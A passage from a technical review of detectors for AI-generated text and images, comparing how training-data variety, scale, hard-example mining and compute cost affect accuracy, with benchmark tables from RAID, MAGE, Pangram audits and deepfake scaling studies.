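| Plain BERT | OPT | 72.8 | 73.1 | 76.7 | 78.1 |
| Pu and colleagues' detector | OPT | 73.1 | 73.9 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Plain BERT | FLAN-T5 | 51.2 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| Pu and colleagues' detector | FLAN-T5 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 |

Training on five model families instead of two raised plain BERT's accuracy by 5.3 points on OPT and 6.9 on FLAN-T5. The new detector, which is designed to ignore the marks of individual generators, gained more, about ten points on each. But another detector, IT:CLUST, scored 69.4% on OPT with two families and 68.4% with five.

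Pu and colleagues conclude that variety, not volume, drives generalisation. Their experiment shows that variety helps at a fixed training size, but it does not vary the size, so it cannot show which matters more. Their main experiment allows a rough comparison, because its detectors trained on six families and had close to ten times as many texts available. In that experiment, BERT reached 82.1% on OPT and 60.9% on FLAN-T5, only 4.0 and 2.8 points more than with 12,000 texts from five families. Those gains include the effect of the sixth family, so the extra volume did little for BERT.

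Some of the improvement could also come from the choice of families, since Pu and colleagues, unlike Park and Owens, report only one result for each number of families. The choice matters because the families differ so much. When BERT was trained on six families and tested on the seventh, its accuracy ranged from 60.9% on FLAN-T5 to 96.7% on EleutherAI's models, a much wider spread than any gain from adding families.

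Training on a relative of the model left out may help a detector more than training on several unrelated models. Pu and colleagues had dropped some models from MAGE as near-duplicates, including two called T0, which share a base model, T5, with FLAN-T5. On the full MAGE data, which includes T0, BERT's accuracy on FLAN-T5 was 70.5%, up from 60.9% on the reduced data. The full data is also larger, but accuracy rose less on the other model families.

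BERT trained on all of MAGE did poorly on more recent models. Its accuracy was 52.8% on GPT-4, 61.0% on GPT-5, 51.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63.3% on DeepSeek-R1. The new detector scored between 57.1% and 71.0% on the same texts. All these accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold. The GPT-4 texts also come from the four new sources in MAGE's setting 7, so some of the errors may be due to unfamiliar writing. Seven model families are too few to show whether the benefit of variety levels off in text, as it did at about 1,000 generators for images.

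### Variety in the human half

Several recent experiments suggest that a detector trained on one language model's text can also detect text from similar models, provided that the kind of writing stays the same. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained five detectors on ChatGPT's answers in HC3, a collection of questions answered by both people and ChatGPT, and tested them on text from five open models. The RoBERTa detector's AUC was between 97.6% and 99.3% on all five. On ELI5, a set of Reddit answers, the DeBERTa detector's AUC fell to between 49.9% and 60.7%, while ELECTRA's stayed above 91%. ELECTRA had also transferred best between kinds of writing in M4, perhaps because it was pretrained to spot words that another network had swapped in.

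A similar result held for student essays with far less data. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), each detector was trained on 300 essays from one model and 100 by people, and worked well on essays from similar GPT models. More training text adds little within one kind of writing. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), simple linear classifiers came close to their best AUC with 10 to 100 training texts.

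A single model can also produce varied text if the user changes its sampling settings, which control how often it picks less likely words. Detectors in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) often failed on settings they had not trained on. Training on an even mixture of settings raised accuracy to at least 95% on all of them. But the mixture varied only the machine-written half of the training data, and the detector was very brittle when the researchers replaced the human-written BBC articles in the test set with news from a general web crawl.

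Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten sources and tested it on the tenth. The average AUC was 93.4%, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, recall averaged 58.8%, compared with 80.1% when the detector had trained on all ten. Recall ranged from 27.4% for one news source to 86.6% for Reddit arguments. The detector gave 60.4% of the human texts a probability of at least 95% of being machine-generated.

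Shen and colleagues tested whether more sources would help, using four whole benchmarks. IntelLabs consists of peer reviews, FAID of academic writing, and MIRAGE of texts from five fields, all written, polished or rewritten by a model. They trained a detector on each benchmark alone and then on pools of three, always testing on the benchmarks left out of training. The table gives AUC in per cent, using their best pool.

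| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | own data | 53.3 | 78.5 | 75.2 |
| MAGE | 93.1 | own data | 71.8 | 78.7 |
| FAID | 94.9 | 55.1 | own data | 82.8 |
| MIRAGE | 99.5 | 60.5 | 92.0 | own data |
| The three other benchmarks | 99.7 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 86.8 |

Pooling clearly improved results on MIRAGE, barely improved them on IntelLabs and MAGE, and lowered them by nine points on FAID compared with training on MIRAGE alone. Detectors trained on other datasets did poorly on MAGE, where the best result, 72.5%, came from a detector that OpenAI built in 2019 for GPT-2. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the older models in MAGE. A dataset that covers 27 models can still leave out the ones people use, and detectors trained on today's models can fail to catch text from older ones.

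The MIRAGE row is the most surprising. Its detector trained on only 1,000 texts, 500 written by humans and GPT-3.5's polished version of each. It still beat the detector trained on MAGE's roughly 319,000 texts on IntelLabs and FAID, the two benchmarks that neither had trained on. Polished copies keep the subject and most of the content, so they are the closest text equivalent to the paired images of B-Free and DDA. But GPT-3.5 is also more like the chat models in IntelLabs and FAID than most of MAGE's generators are, so pairing may not fully explain the result. Good ranking also did not make the detector usable everywhere. On FAID, its AUC was 92.0%, but it caught only 4.2% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

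A few labelled texts from the new source helped more reliably than pooling. Shen and colleagues prepared a version of the detector for quick adaptation, adjusted it with ten human and ten machine texts from the MAGE source left out of training, and combined its scores with the original detector's. Average recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 58.8% to 69.0%, and recall improved for nine of the ten sources. In a test on HC3, adapting with five texts of each kind worked as well as adapting with fifty.

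## Text: real posts and very large training collections

Even a few correctly labelled texts from a new source can be hard to find. Images come with clues to their origin, such as hashtags, known accounts and visible mistakes. But a paragraph pasted from a chatbot looks like any other, and people seldom mention where it came from, so nobody can confirm who or what wrote most text posted online. This limits the data available for both training and testing text detectors.

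### Old human text and prompted machine text

To avoid labelling AI text as human, researchers take their human text from before chatbots were common. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate from a sample of 5.1 million Common Crawl pages that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. Labelling every page downloaded today as "human" would therefore make roughly a quarter of the labels wrong. Some projects use only text from before 2022, and others set the cutoff at 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

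To get machine-written text, researchers usually prompt language models themselves. They also use chat logs, which show exactly which words the model wrote but not how the user changed them before posting. Researchers can also record people while they write. AITDNA, one of the collections that Visokay and colleagues use, has 353 English essays and scientific texts by recruited writers, who wrote 258 of them with a current model. The model's median share of the text was 77%.

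Usually only the human half of a text detector's training data comes from the wild. The machine half is generated in the lab, as in Community Forensics. The human writing is also several years old, and a detector might use its age as a shortcut, for example by separating a 2019 review from a 2026 imitation by the products they mention.

The date rule also limits researchers to measuring one of the two kinds of error on real posts. They can calculate a false-positive rate from sufficiently old texts, where every flag is a false alarm. They cannot measure recall on recent posts, because nobody knows which of them are AI-generated. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, say they cannot estimate how many AI essays their detectors missed. Recall figures for text almost always come from material that researchers generated or commissioned.

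More data cannot settle whether human text edited by a language model should count as AI-generated. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, and in one of its benchmarks the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. The commercial detector Pangram defines AI-edited text differently, so the study does not score Pangram on edited texts.

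### RAID: twelve detectors on eight kinds of writing

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of existing detectors. The team collected about 2,000 human texts from before 2022 in each of eight kinds of writing, including news, recipes, poetry, Reddit posts and film reviews. They had eleven language models write texts with the same titles, varied how each model picks its words, and applied eleven alterations to the results, such as misspellings and paraphrasing. This produced more than six million texts.

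The team did not train any detectors on them. It ran twelve existing detectors, each with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of RAID's human texts. The table gives the percentage of unaltered machine texts that six of these detectors caught.

| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral, base | Mistral, chat | All 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 84.0 | 65.4 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 65.9 | 59.1 |
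| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT | 36.7 | 66.1 | 30.0 | 17.7 | 69.9 | 44.8 |
| RADAR | 64.7 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 54.1 | 83.6 | 70.9 |
| Binoculars | 68.9 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 91.7 | 79.6 |
| GPTZero | 38.8 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 28.9 | 95.6 | 66.5 |
| Originality.ai | 99.1 | 98.2 | 89.9 | 71.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that detectors do better on models and kinds of writing that were in their training data, and that developers need training data from many generators. The evidence is consistent with this, but most of it is indirect. Detector companies do not publish their training data, so the team inferred GPTZero's from its scores. Binoculars, the best of the free detectors, is not trained on labelled texts. It compares how predictable a text is to two related language models.

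The two RoBERTa detectors provide the closest to a controlled comparison in RAID, because they share a network and differ mainly in their training data. The one trained on GPT-2 text caught as many ChatGPT texts as the one trained on ChatGPT text, and far more from most other models. Its training data covered many kinds of web writing, while the other detector's consisted of answers to questions. This suggests that training on varied writing can matter more than using a recent generator, though the comparison includes only two detectors.

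A detector that worked well on one kind of writing could fail almost completely on another. RADAR, which was trained to withstand paraphrasing, caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews. Changing how a model selected words had similar effects. On news, Binoculars caught every GPT-4 text generated by always selecting the most likely next word, but only 0.1% of Mistral texts generated by random sampling with a repetition penalty. Replacing some letters with look-alikes from other alphabets cut Originality.ai's recall from 85.0% to 9.3% but left GPTZero's almost unchanged.

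### Short posts

RAID's texts are a few hundred words long, while a post on X may have fifty or a hundred. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024) tested the shorter format in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*. They cut CNN articles to 500 characters and had language models continue the first ten words of each to the same length. They then trained detectors based on ELECTRA, which had also transferred well in M4. They trained one version on text generated by Mistral alone and another on text from a mixture of Mistral, Phi-2 and Gemma.

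The table shows the percentage of posts each detector caught from Zephyr, a chat model that neither ELECTRA version had trained on. The thresholds allowed false alarms on about 5% of CNN texts. The last two columns give the percentage of human texts accepted as human, first from CNN and then from 10,000 BBC articles.

| Detector | Unaltered | More random word choice | Repetition penalty | Tweet-style prompt | Paraphrased | CNN accepted | BBC accepted |
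|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, one model | 93 | 77 | 59 | 58 | 71 | 96 | 68 |
| ELECTRA, three models | 95 | 88 | 85 | 84 | 94 | 94 | 60 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 86 | 54 | 24 | 42 | 45 | 95 | 95 |
| GPTZero | 88 | 54 | 89 | 99 | 90 | 93 | 90 |

Training on text from three models instead of one made the detector much harder to evade, although none of the alterations were in its training data. But it also wrongly flagged 40% of the BBC articles, against 32% for the detector trained on one model. All the human text in training came from CNN, and the researchers think the detectors overfitted to it. They suggest that the BBC articles differ from CNN's mostly in using British English.

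Fast-DetectGPT, which like Binoculars needs no labelled training texts, classified as many BBC articles as human-written as it did CNN articles. MAGE's Longformer also made most of its mistakes on human writing unlike its training data. A trained detector can evidently do worse than an untrained one when its training set covers only a narrow range of human writing.

RAID's results were a poor guide to this test. In RAID, Fast-DetectGPT and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector each scored 99% in a similar setting, news written by the chat version of Mistral. On Zephyr's short posts, they caught 86% and 57%. Length probably explains part of the gap, since RAID's texts from the Mistral chat model are more than twice as long.

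More recent tests on social media are no more encouraging than these 2024 experiments. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 posts on eleven controversial topics. Detectors worked when the defender knew the generators and could use them, as research usually assumes, but did far worse when the posts came from a model that an attacker had fine-tuned and kept private.

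*CrisisFake* (2026) tested a released detector for social media on posts about disasters. The detector flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50.6%, about the same as guessing. Training on data from a real platform was therefore not enough to make it work on disaster posts. Another detector flagged only 1.8% of the AI posts and 1.4% of the human ones.

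### One rewriting prompt against two hundred

People also ask for text in many different ways, while a lab dataset often uses one fixed prompt. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Rewrite*, measured how much a fixed prompt weakens a detector. They collected 200 human paragraphs in each of 21 subjects, from legal documents to food reviews, and had four models rewrite every paragraph. In one version of the dataset, the prompt was always "Rewrite this for me please." In the other, they drew each prompt at random from a list of 200, which included requests for a more formal text, a friendlier one or one that would fool a detector.

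The experiment used RAIDAR, a detector that has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much changes. Models tend to change AI-generated text less than human writing, and a small classifier sets the boundary between the two. The team trained the classifier on each version and tested both resulting classifiers on texts from the 200 prompts.

| Model that does the rewriting | Trained on one prompt | Trained on 200 prompts |
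|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.9 | 79.7 |

The figures are AUCs in per cent. Prompt variety raised them by only 2.7 and 0.8 points, even though the detector in the second column had the advantage of being tested on the same list of prompts it was trained on. RAIDAR may be poorly suited to showing a large effect, though, because training adjusts only the classifier on top, as with a frozen encoder.

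In the same study, Li and colleagues found a clearer effect when they compared whole training sets. Their detector fine-tunes the rewriting model to change human text more and AI text less. They trained it once on their own data, which covers 21 subjects, and once on the same number of texts from MAGE, then tested both versions on M4. The AUC was 65.6% after training on their data and 49.6%, no better than guessing, after training on MAGE. Because the training sets were the same size, their content must account for the 16-point gap, but the newer generators in Li and colleagues' data could matter as much as the range of subjects. They also describe M4's subjects as not overlapping with theirs, although both collections include Wikipedia and scientific abstracts.

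How the detector uses the data mattered even more. A Llama model trained directly to classify the same texts had an AUC of 97.7% on held-out texts from the 21 subjects and 14.3% on M4. Even with 21 subjects in its training data, it usually scored human texts in M4 as more likely to be machine-written than the machine texts, probably because it had learned some feature that indicates machine writing in the training data but human writing in M4.

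### Pangram's recipe

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe a much larger attempt to improve the human-written half of the training data. They work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector. They start with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, over half of them business and product reviews.

For each human training text, a language model writes a "mirror", a machine text on the same subject and of about the same length. For a three-star restaurant review, the prompt asks for another three-star review of the same restaurant with the same number of words. For an essay, the model first proposes a title for the original, then writes a new essay with that title. Some prompts also include the original's opening sentences, which pushes the model towards its style. Filters remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".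 Mirrors serve the same purpose as paired images, but they resemble their originals only about as closely as Park and Owens's caption-matched images did.

Adding more of this material at random stopped helping quite early. Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 texts per kind of writing, or 400,000 in total, and a million texts could not push it above 98%. Emi and Spero think that most examples are so easy that the network soon learns nothing from them. They therefore went looking for hard ones:

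1. Train a detector on about 360,000 texts.
2. Run it over the pool of human documents and collect those it wrongly flags.
3. Add up to 10,000 of these per kind of writing, along with a new mirror for each.
4. Retrain, and repeat for as long as the detector improves.

The detector trains on only a small part of the pool of 28 million documents, but a large pool is needed to find enough of its mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags a share r of human texts, finding m such texts takes about m/r documents. At a rate of 2%, finding 10,000 mistakes takes half a million documents, and mistakes become much rarer after the first round. The table multiplies the size of each part of the pool by the first detector's error rate. The results are slightly too high because Emi and Spero set aside four million documents for testing.

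| Kind of writing | Human texts in the pool | Wrongly flagged at first | Mistakes available to a first search | Wrongly flagged at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 15,000,000 | 1.81% | 270,000 | 0.02% |
| Books | 7,000,000 | 0.85% | 60,000 | 0.01% |
| Scientific papers | 3,000,000 | 1.54% | 46,000 | 0.04% |
| Wikipedia | 1,000,000 | 5.34% | 53,000 | 0.05% |
| Questions and answers | 1,000,000 | 2.52% | 25,000 | 0.009% |
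| News | 500,000 | 0.55% | 2,800 | 0.001% |
| Creative writing | 300,000 | 1.51% | 4,500 | 0.02% |
| English as a second language | 165,000 | 1.44% | 2,400 | 0.01% |
| Student writing | 23,000 | 0.75% | 170 | 0.04% |
| Email | 16,000 | 6.60% | not searched | 0.00% |

The false-positive rate on the held-out documents, weighted by kind of writing, fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. This is the best evidence in text that a very large real-world collection helps, because the network and the method of making machine texts stayed the same. The gain came from having enough real writing to find the unusual cases. Size alone does not explain it, since one round adds at most 160,000 texts and a random million had already done worse.

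However, most of the held-out documents come from the same sources as the training pool, so they do not test unfamiliar writing. Email does, because Emi and Spero kept it out of training, but the error rates they report for it conflict. The 0.00% in the table is supposed to be for a detector that never trained on email. Elsewhere they give that detector's error rate as 0.8% on Enron emails, and report zero errors only after retraining on some of those emails. Even 0.8% is a large improvement on 6.60%. They also write that performance did not change on student writing, which they did not search for mistakes, but their figures show the error rate falling from 0.75% to 0.04%.

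A detector's false-positive rate can also fall because it has become less likely to flag any text, whether human or AI. The mirrors should prevent that, and the finished detector caught at least 99.6% of texts from each of seven open models outside its training data, at a false-positive rate of 1%. But Emi and Spero do not report recall on the same texts before and after the search.

### What outside tests of Pangram found

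Independent audits agree that Pangram performs well, but they provide much less evidence of why, because commercial detectors differ in their networks, thresholds and training data. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa detector, and declared no conflicts of interest. Chicago Booth, the business school where they work, describes the data as about 2,000 human passages of six kinds, including consumer reviews, restaurant reviews and résumés, with imitations from four language models. Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the audit, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), adds that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

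Two smaller comparisons from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gives Pangram an overall score of 0.982 at a fixed threshold, against 0.909 for GPTZero and 0.897 for Originality.ai, which flagged more human text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts from RAID. Zero errors in 200 texts is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%, and RAID is public, so the companies could have trained on it.

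Visokay and colleagues ran a harder test on real web pages from 2019 to 2021. They used a smaller detector that Pangram released for free, a fine-tuned Llama model, and set its threshold to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark. On the web, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so menus and other template text may have triggered them. Binoculars, with the same 1% target, flagged 3.0% of the English pages and 2.8% of the mixed-language pages.

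The commercial Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 such pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that the free detector flagged. Both detectors come from one company, and a broader training collection would explain the difference between them, though a better network could too. Pangram 4 did less well at catching machine text. The overlaps that Visokay and colleagues report imply that it caught about 87% of a sample from RAID, against 72% for the free detector, and on texts in other languages it caught 71%. Rewriting lowers recall further. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram's high scores for AI versions of academic texts largely disappeared after a tool made the texts sound more human.

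The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied are probably the fairest test of false alarms. They were private essays by applicants to an American master's programme, so detectors are unlikely to have trained on them. ChatGPT appeared one day before the 2022 deadline, so the researchers treat every flag from 2020 to 2022 as a mistake. The table gives the percentages for the three years in order.

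| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.5, 1.4 |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4, 1.0, 1.6 | 6.4, 4.7, 6.8 |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4, 1.6, 2.8 | 6.3, 7.2, 11.9 |

Both detectors did very well on their strictest setting. Counting "mixed" verdicts as flags made Pangram's error rate many times higher, at 2.8% per essay. Since each applicant wrote five essays, nearly 12% of the 2022 applicants would have had at least one wrongly flagged. Random errors would give about 13% (1 − 0.972⁵), so the mistakes were spread over many applicants rather than concentrated on a few with unusual styles. Visokay and colleagues count a "mixed" verdict as a flag, while Epoch AI, a research group that tested three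 commercial detectors, counts it as a miss when the text is entirely AI-written.

Stray text around an essay also affected the results. When Isley and colleagues removed copied essay questions and headers, 1,015 labels changed, 865 of them from AI to another label.

Pangram's "mixed" errors doubled between 2020 and 2022, which could be due to chance, a few early users of ChatGPT, or the first signs of the detector ageing. All these audits take their human texts from 2022 or earlier, close to the period of Pangram's training texts. *Frontier models need only one text*, which uses general-purpose language models as detectors, counted false alarms only on 9,687 documents whose human authorship its researchers could trust. The false-alarm rates were near zero overall but rose on the newer documents.

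## What training at this scale costs

A detector needs fresh examples as it becomes outdated, and every large collection described so far took computing, labour or both to build. The work includes making or collecting the examples, checking their labels, training, and retraining when new generators appear. Where published figures allow a comparison, training takes much less computing than making the images. Computing is usually measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

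### Making the examples

*Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports the computing needed both to generate a large dataset and to train a detector on it. The dataset, ScaleDF, has 5.8 million real images from 51 existing datasets and 8.8 million fakes made with 102 methods, including face swapping, talking-face animation and full-face synthesis. Generating the fakes took about 20,000 GPU-hours on A100 data-centre processors, or about eight seconds per image. That is about 125 times the 160 or so GPU-hours that one training run takes. The detectors look for faces that AI has made or altered, so the results may not hold for landscapes or art.

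Other methods need less compute. By the DDA paper's estimates, B-Free's images took about three seconds each and DDA's autoencoder copies about a fifth of a second. At three to eight seconds per image, the 2.7 million AI images in Community Forensics would take roughly 2,200 to 6,200 GPU-hours. That is only a guess, because the supplement by Park and Owens lists the batch size and number of training steps but no hardware or hours. The estimate also leaves out downloading and loading 4,763 community models to get about 403 images from each. Anyone sharing the images would also have to read the generators' licences, of which there are more than 30.

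Machine text has to be generated, unlike human text and collected images. The method that Emi and Spero used for Pangram also requires a search, in which the detector reads about 24 million human documents to find its own mistakes. Reading a document takes roughly a third of the computing of training on it, because training also has to work out how to change the weights. One search therefore takes about as much computing as 22 training passes over their first training set of 360,000 texts.

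### Checking the labels

The labels of collected images need checking, and Konstantinidou and colleagues reviewed all 10,000 images in ITW-SM by hand. They do not report how long this took. At an assumed ten seconds per image, one person would need about 28 hours for ITW-SM and about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, for the 600,000 TWIGMA images in the same team's Twitter training set. This is probably why people check test sets image by image but use training sets largely as they find them.

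Checking a sample takes far less work, but it only measures the errors. The review of 300 fact-checking images gave a precision of about 92%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If that estimate is right, around 230 of the 2,884 AI images used for training were mislabelled, and they stayed in the training set.

### One training run, worked through

The cost of a training run depends on the number of images, the work per image and the number of passes over the data.

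Community Forensics has 5.4 million training images, including photographs. GAPL uses a subset of 550,000, about a tenth as many. Higher resolution also increases computation. A transformer cuts an image into small square patches, often 16 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel image has 14 × 14 = 196 patches and a 384-pixel image has 24 × 24 = 576, or 2.9 times as many. For the same network, moving from the subset at 224 pixels to the full set at 384 pixels multiplies the patches in each pass through the training data by 9.8 × 2.9, or about 29.

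The patch count slightly understates the effect of resolution, because a transformer also compares every patch with every other patch. For N patches and a network that describes each patch with D numbers, one layer needs about

12·N·D² + 2·N²·D

multiplications. Community Forensics uses ViT-S, a network with 12 layers and D = 384. Going from 196 to 576 patches raises its work by a factor of 3.4 instead of 2.9.

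The network matters more than either. GAPL uses CLIP's ViT-L, which has 24 layers, D = 1,024 and 14-pixel patches. The table gives the formula's result for one pass over each training set.

| Detector | Images | Patches per image | Multiplications per image (billions) | Multiplications per pass (quadrillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Forensics, 224 pixels | 5.4 million | 196 | 4.5 | 24 |
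| Community Forensics, 384 pixels | 5.4 million | 576 | 15.3 | 83 |
| GAPL, 224 pixels | 550,000 | 256 | 80.5 | 44 |

A training pass for GAPL takes nearly twice as much compute as a pass over the full set with the small network, even though GAPL uses only a tenth of the images. LoRA saves memory, but every image still has to go through the whole encoder.

A small training set can also take a lot of compute if the images are large. B-Free trains on 504-pixel crops of 1,296 patches each. One pass over its 309,102 AI images and an equal number of photographs processes about 800 million patches, three quarters as many as one pass over all of Community Forensics at 224 pixels.

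The number of passes through the training data varies widely. Park and Owens trained for 52,000 steps, which processed 26.6 million images, or about five passes. In their test, mAP levelled off after about 3,000 steps, so most of the training improved it little. Qin and colleagues set no fixed length for GAPL's main stage. They held out 5% of the images and stopped training once accuracy on them reached 99.9% or had not improved for three passes.

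ScaleDF's figures can be used to convert these counts into rough times. Its standard network, ViT-B, needs about 17 billion multiplications per image, and a run of 20 passes over 14 million images takes 160 GPU-hours. At the same speed, the whole Community Forensics run would take about 4 GPU-hours at 224 pixels and 13 at 384, and each GAPL pass about an hour and a half. Real runs are likely to take longer, since loading and altering images takes up much of the training time for small networks, and Park and Owens alter their images heavily. Still, the estimate is consistent with Qin and colleagues training GAPL on two consumer graphics cards.

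A study takes more compute than a single training run because researchers train many detectors. Konstantinidou and colleagues used more than 1,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained roughly 25 detectors to compare training data, encoders, cropping and augmentation, which averages about 40 GPU-hours per detector, including tests.

### A curve for predicting the error

If making images is the main expense, it helps to know how much each additional source is worth. Wang and colleagues measured this by training detectors on random selections of ScaleDF. The training part has 46 sources of real faces and 88 forgery methods. For each number of sources or methods they drew ten selections, and they averaged the AUC over seven test sets, six of them existing benchmarks. The results followed a power law,

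1 − AUC = A · N^(−α),

where N is the number of real sources or the number of forgery methods. For real sources, A = 0.729 and α = 0.476. For methods, A = 0.618 and α = 0.375.

With 16 real sources, for example, the curve gives an error of 0.729 × 16^(−0.476) = 0.195, or an AUC of 80.5%. Doubling the number of real sources multiplies the error by 0.72, and doubling the number of methods multiplies it by 0.77. The table compares the curve for real sources with the measured AUCs, in per cent.

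| Real sources | Curve | Measured average | Lowest and highest selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 60.3, 77.1 |
| 16 | 80.5 | 79.8 | 67.6, 85.6 |
| 32 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 80.8, 87.4 |
| 46 | 88.2 | 88.6 | single run |

The curve fits the averages well, but the last column shows how much the results depend on which sources a team has. The best selection of 16 sources beat three of the ten selections of 32.

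The number of images follows a different curve, which flattens:

1 − AUC = 0.112 + 21,000 · (N + 134,000)^(−0.915).

The fitted scaling curve gives an AUC of 84.2% for 1.4 million images and 88.2% for 14 million. Another tenfold increase, to 140 million, would add only half a point, because the error (1 − AUC) cannot fall below 0.112 unless the sources or methods change. Park and Owens found a plateau much earlier, at about 27,000 images, but they tested a different task and a smaller network.

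When Wang and colleagues kept all 88 methods but only a tenth of the fake images, AUC fell from 88.6% to 87.6%. Making a tenth of the images should take about a tenth of the computing, so most of the 20,000 GPU-hours added only one point. Augmentation with random compression and other alterations raised AUC from 81.8% to 88.6% without any additional images, a much larger gain than using ten times as many.

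Wang and colleagues predict that an AUC of 95% would take about 300 real sources or 700 methods. Their constants give 94.7% for 700 methods, and reaching 95% would take about 820. At ScaleDF's average of about 225 GPU-hours per training method, adding the 730 methods it lacks would take around 165,000 GPU-hours. With a tenth of the images per method, all 820 would take fewer GPU-hours than ScaleDF did, although someone would still have to find and install 820 working methods. Real sources are harder to add. Wang and colleagues tried to include every public dataset of real faces and ended up with 51, so reaching 300 would mean collecting new photographs, perhaps from social media.

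Predictions this far out are uncertain because the curve fits data only up to 46 sources and 88 methods, and it may not hold at several times those numbers. A power law also implies that the error approaches zero, but Park and Owens found that adding generators stopped helping at about 1,000.

The experiment on real sources may also overstate the value of adding them. Wang and colleagues made many of the fakes by altering faces from the real training datasets, and they kept all the fakes when they dropped real sources. With only eight real sources, most of the other datasets appeared in training only as fakes. A detector could therefore learn to call a face fake based on its source dataset, so adding real sources would improve the score partly by removing that shortcut.

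### Training without generated fakes

Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, question whether a face detector needs generated fakes at all. Many face forgeries end with the same step, pasting a new face F into a background B:

image = M·F + (1 − M)·B,

where the mask M is 1 inside the face, 0 outside it and often something in between at the edge. Yermakov and colleagues argue that detectors mostly look for traces of this pasting. They therefore trained a detector on 25,000 real faces from ScaleDF and on "self-blended" copies, which paste a slightly altered version of a face back onto the same photograph. No generator is involved. The detector adjusts only 106,000 of its network's 316 million weights, and its average AUC on 15 face datasets was 91.3%.

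Another experiment replaced the fakes in existing training sets with self-blended ones. When trained on the real faces of DeepSpeak v2, a set of talking-face videos, and its original fakes, the detector averaged 67.6% on other datasets. When trained on the same real faces and self-blended fakes, it averaged 90.0%.

The 91.3% does not show that this approach beats ScaleDF's 88.6%, since the test sets differ and one score is for whole videos and the other for single images. Yermakov and colleagues also chose their final model using other parts of four of the datasets they tested it on. A weakness of this approach is that detectors that rely on pasting marks also flag harmless edits. One that they tested almost perfectly separated real faces from copies in which the face was just 10% brighter. Images made entirely by a generator have no pasted edge, so the nearest equivalent for them is DDA's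 copies, which take little compute to make.

### Dropping near-duplicates

Tasnim, Uddin and Malik (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, cut the training set after the images exist. They began with about 180,000 images, half of them real, from a ProGAN collection and a collection covering five diffusion generators. CLIP turns each image into a list of 768 numbers, and the program compares images by cosine similarity, which is the product of two lists divided by their lengths:

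similarity = (f₁ · f₂) / (‖f₁‖ ‖f₂‖).

If the lists had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) would have a similarity of 15/25 = 0.6. With a limit of 0.8, the program would drop one image from the first pair and keep both from the second. It then filters the real and fake images separately until the classes are balanced.

The table shows how their detector did on a mixed set of 20 generators and image-processing methods, in per cent.

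| Similarity limit | Images kept | Accuracy | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4,000 | 89.9 | 96.8 |
| 0.7 | 9,000 | 91.3 | 97.7 |
| 0.8 | 19,000 | 92.9 | 98.1 |
| 0.85 | 42,000 | 85.4 | 94.8 |
| 0.9 | 97,000 | 88.0 | 96.6 |
| No filter | 180,000 | 89.7 | 97.5 |

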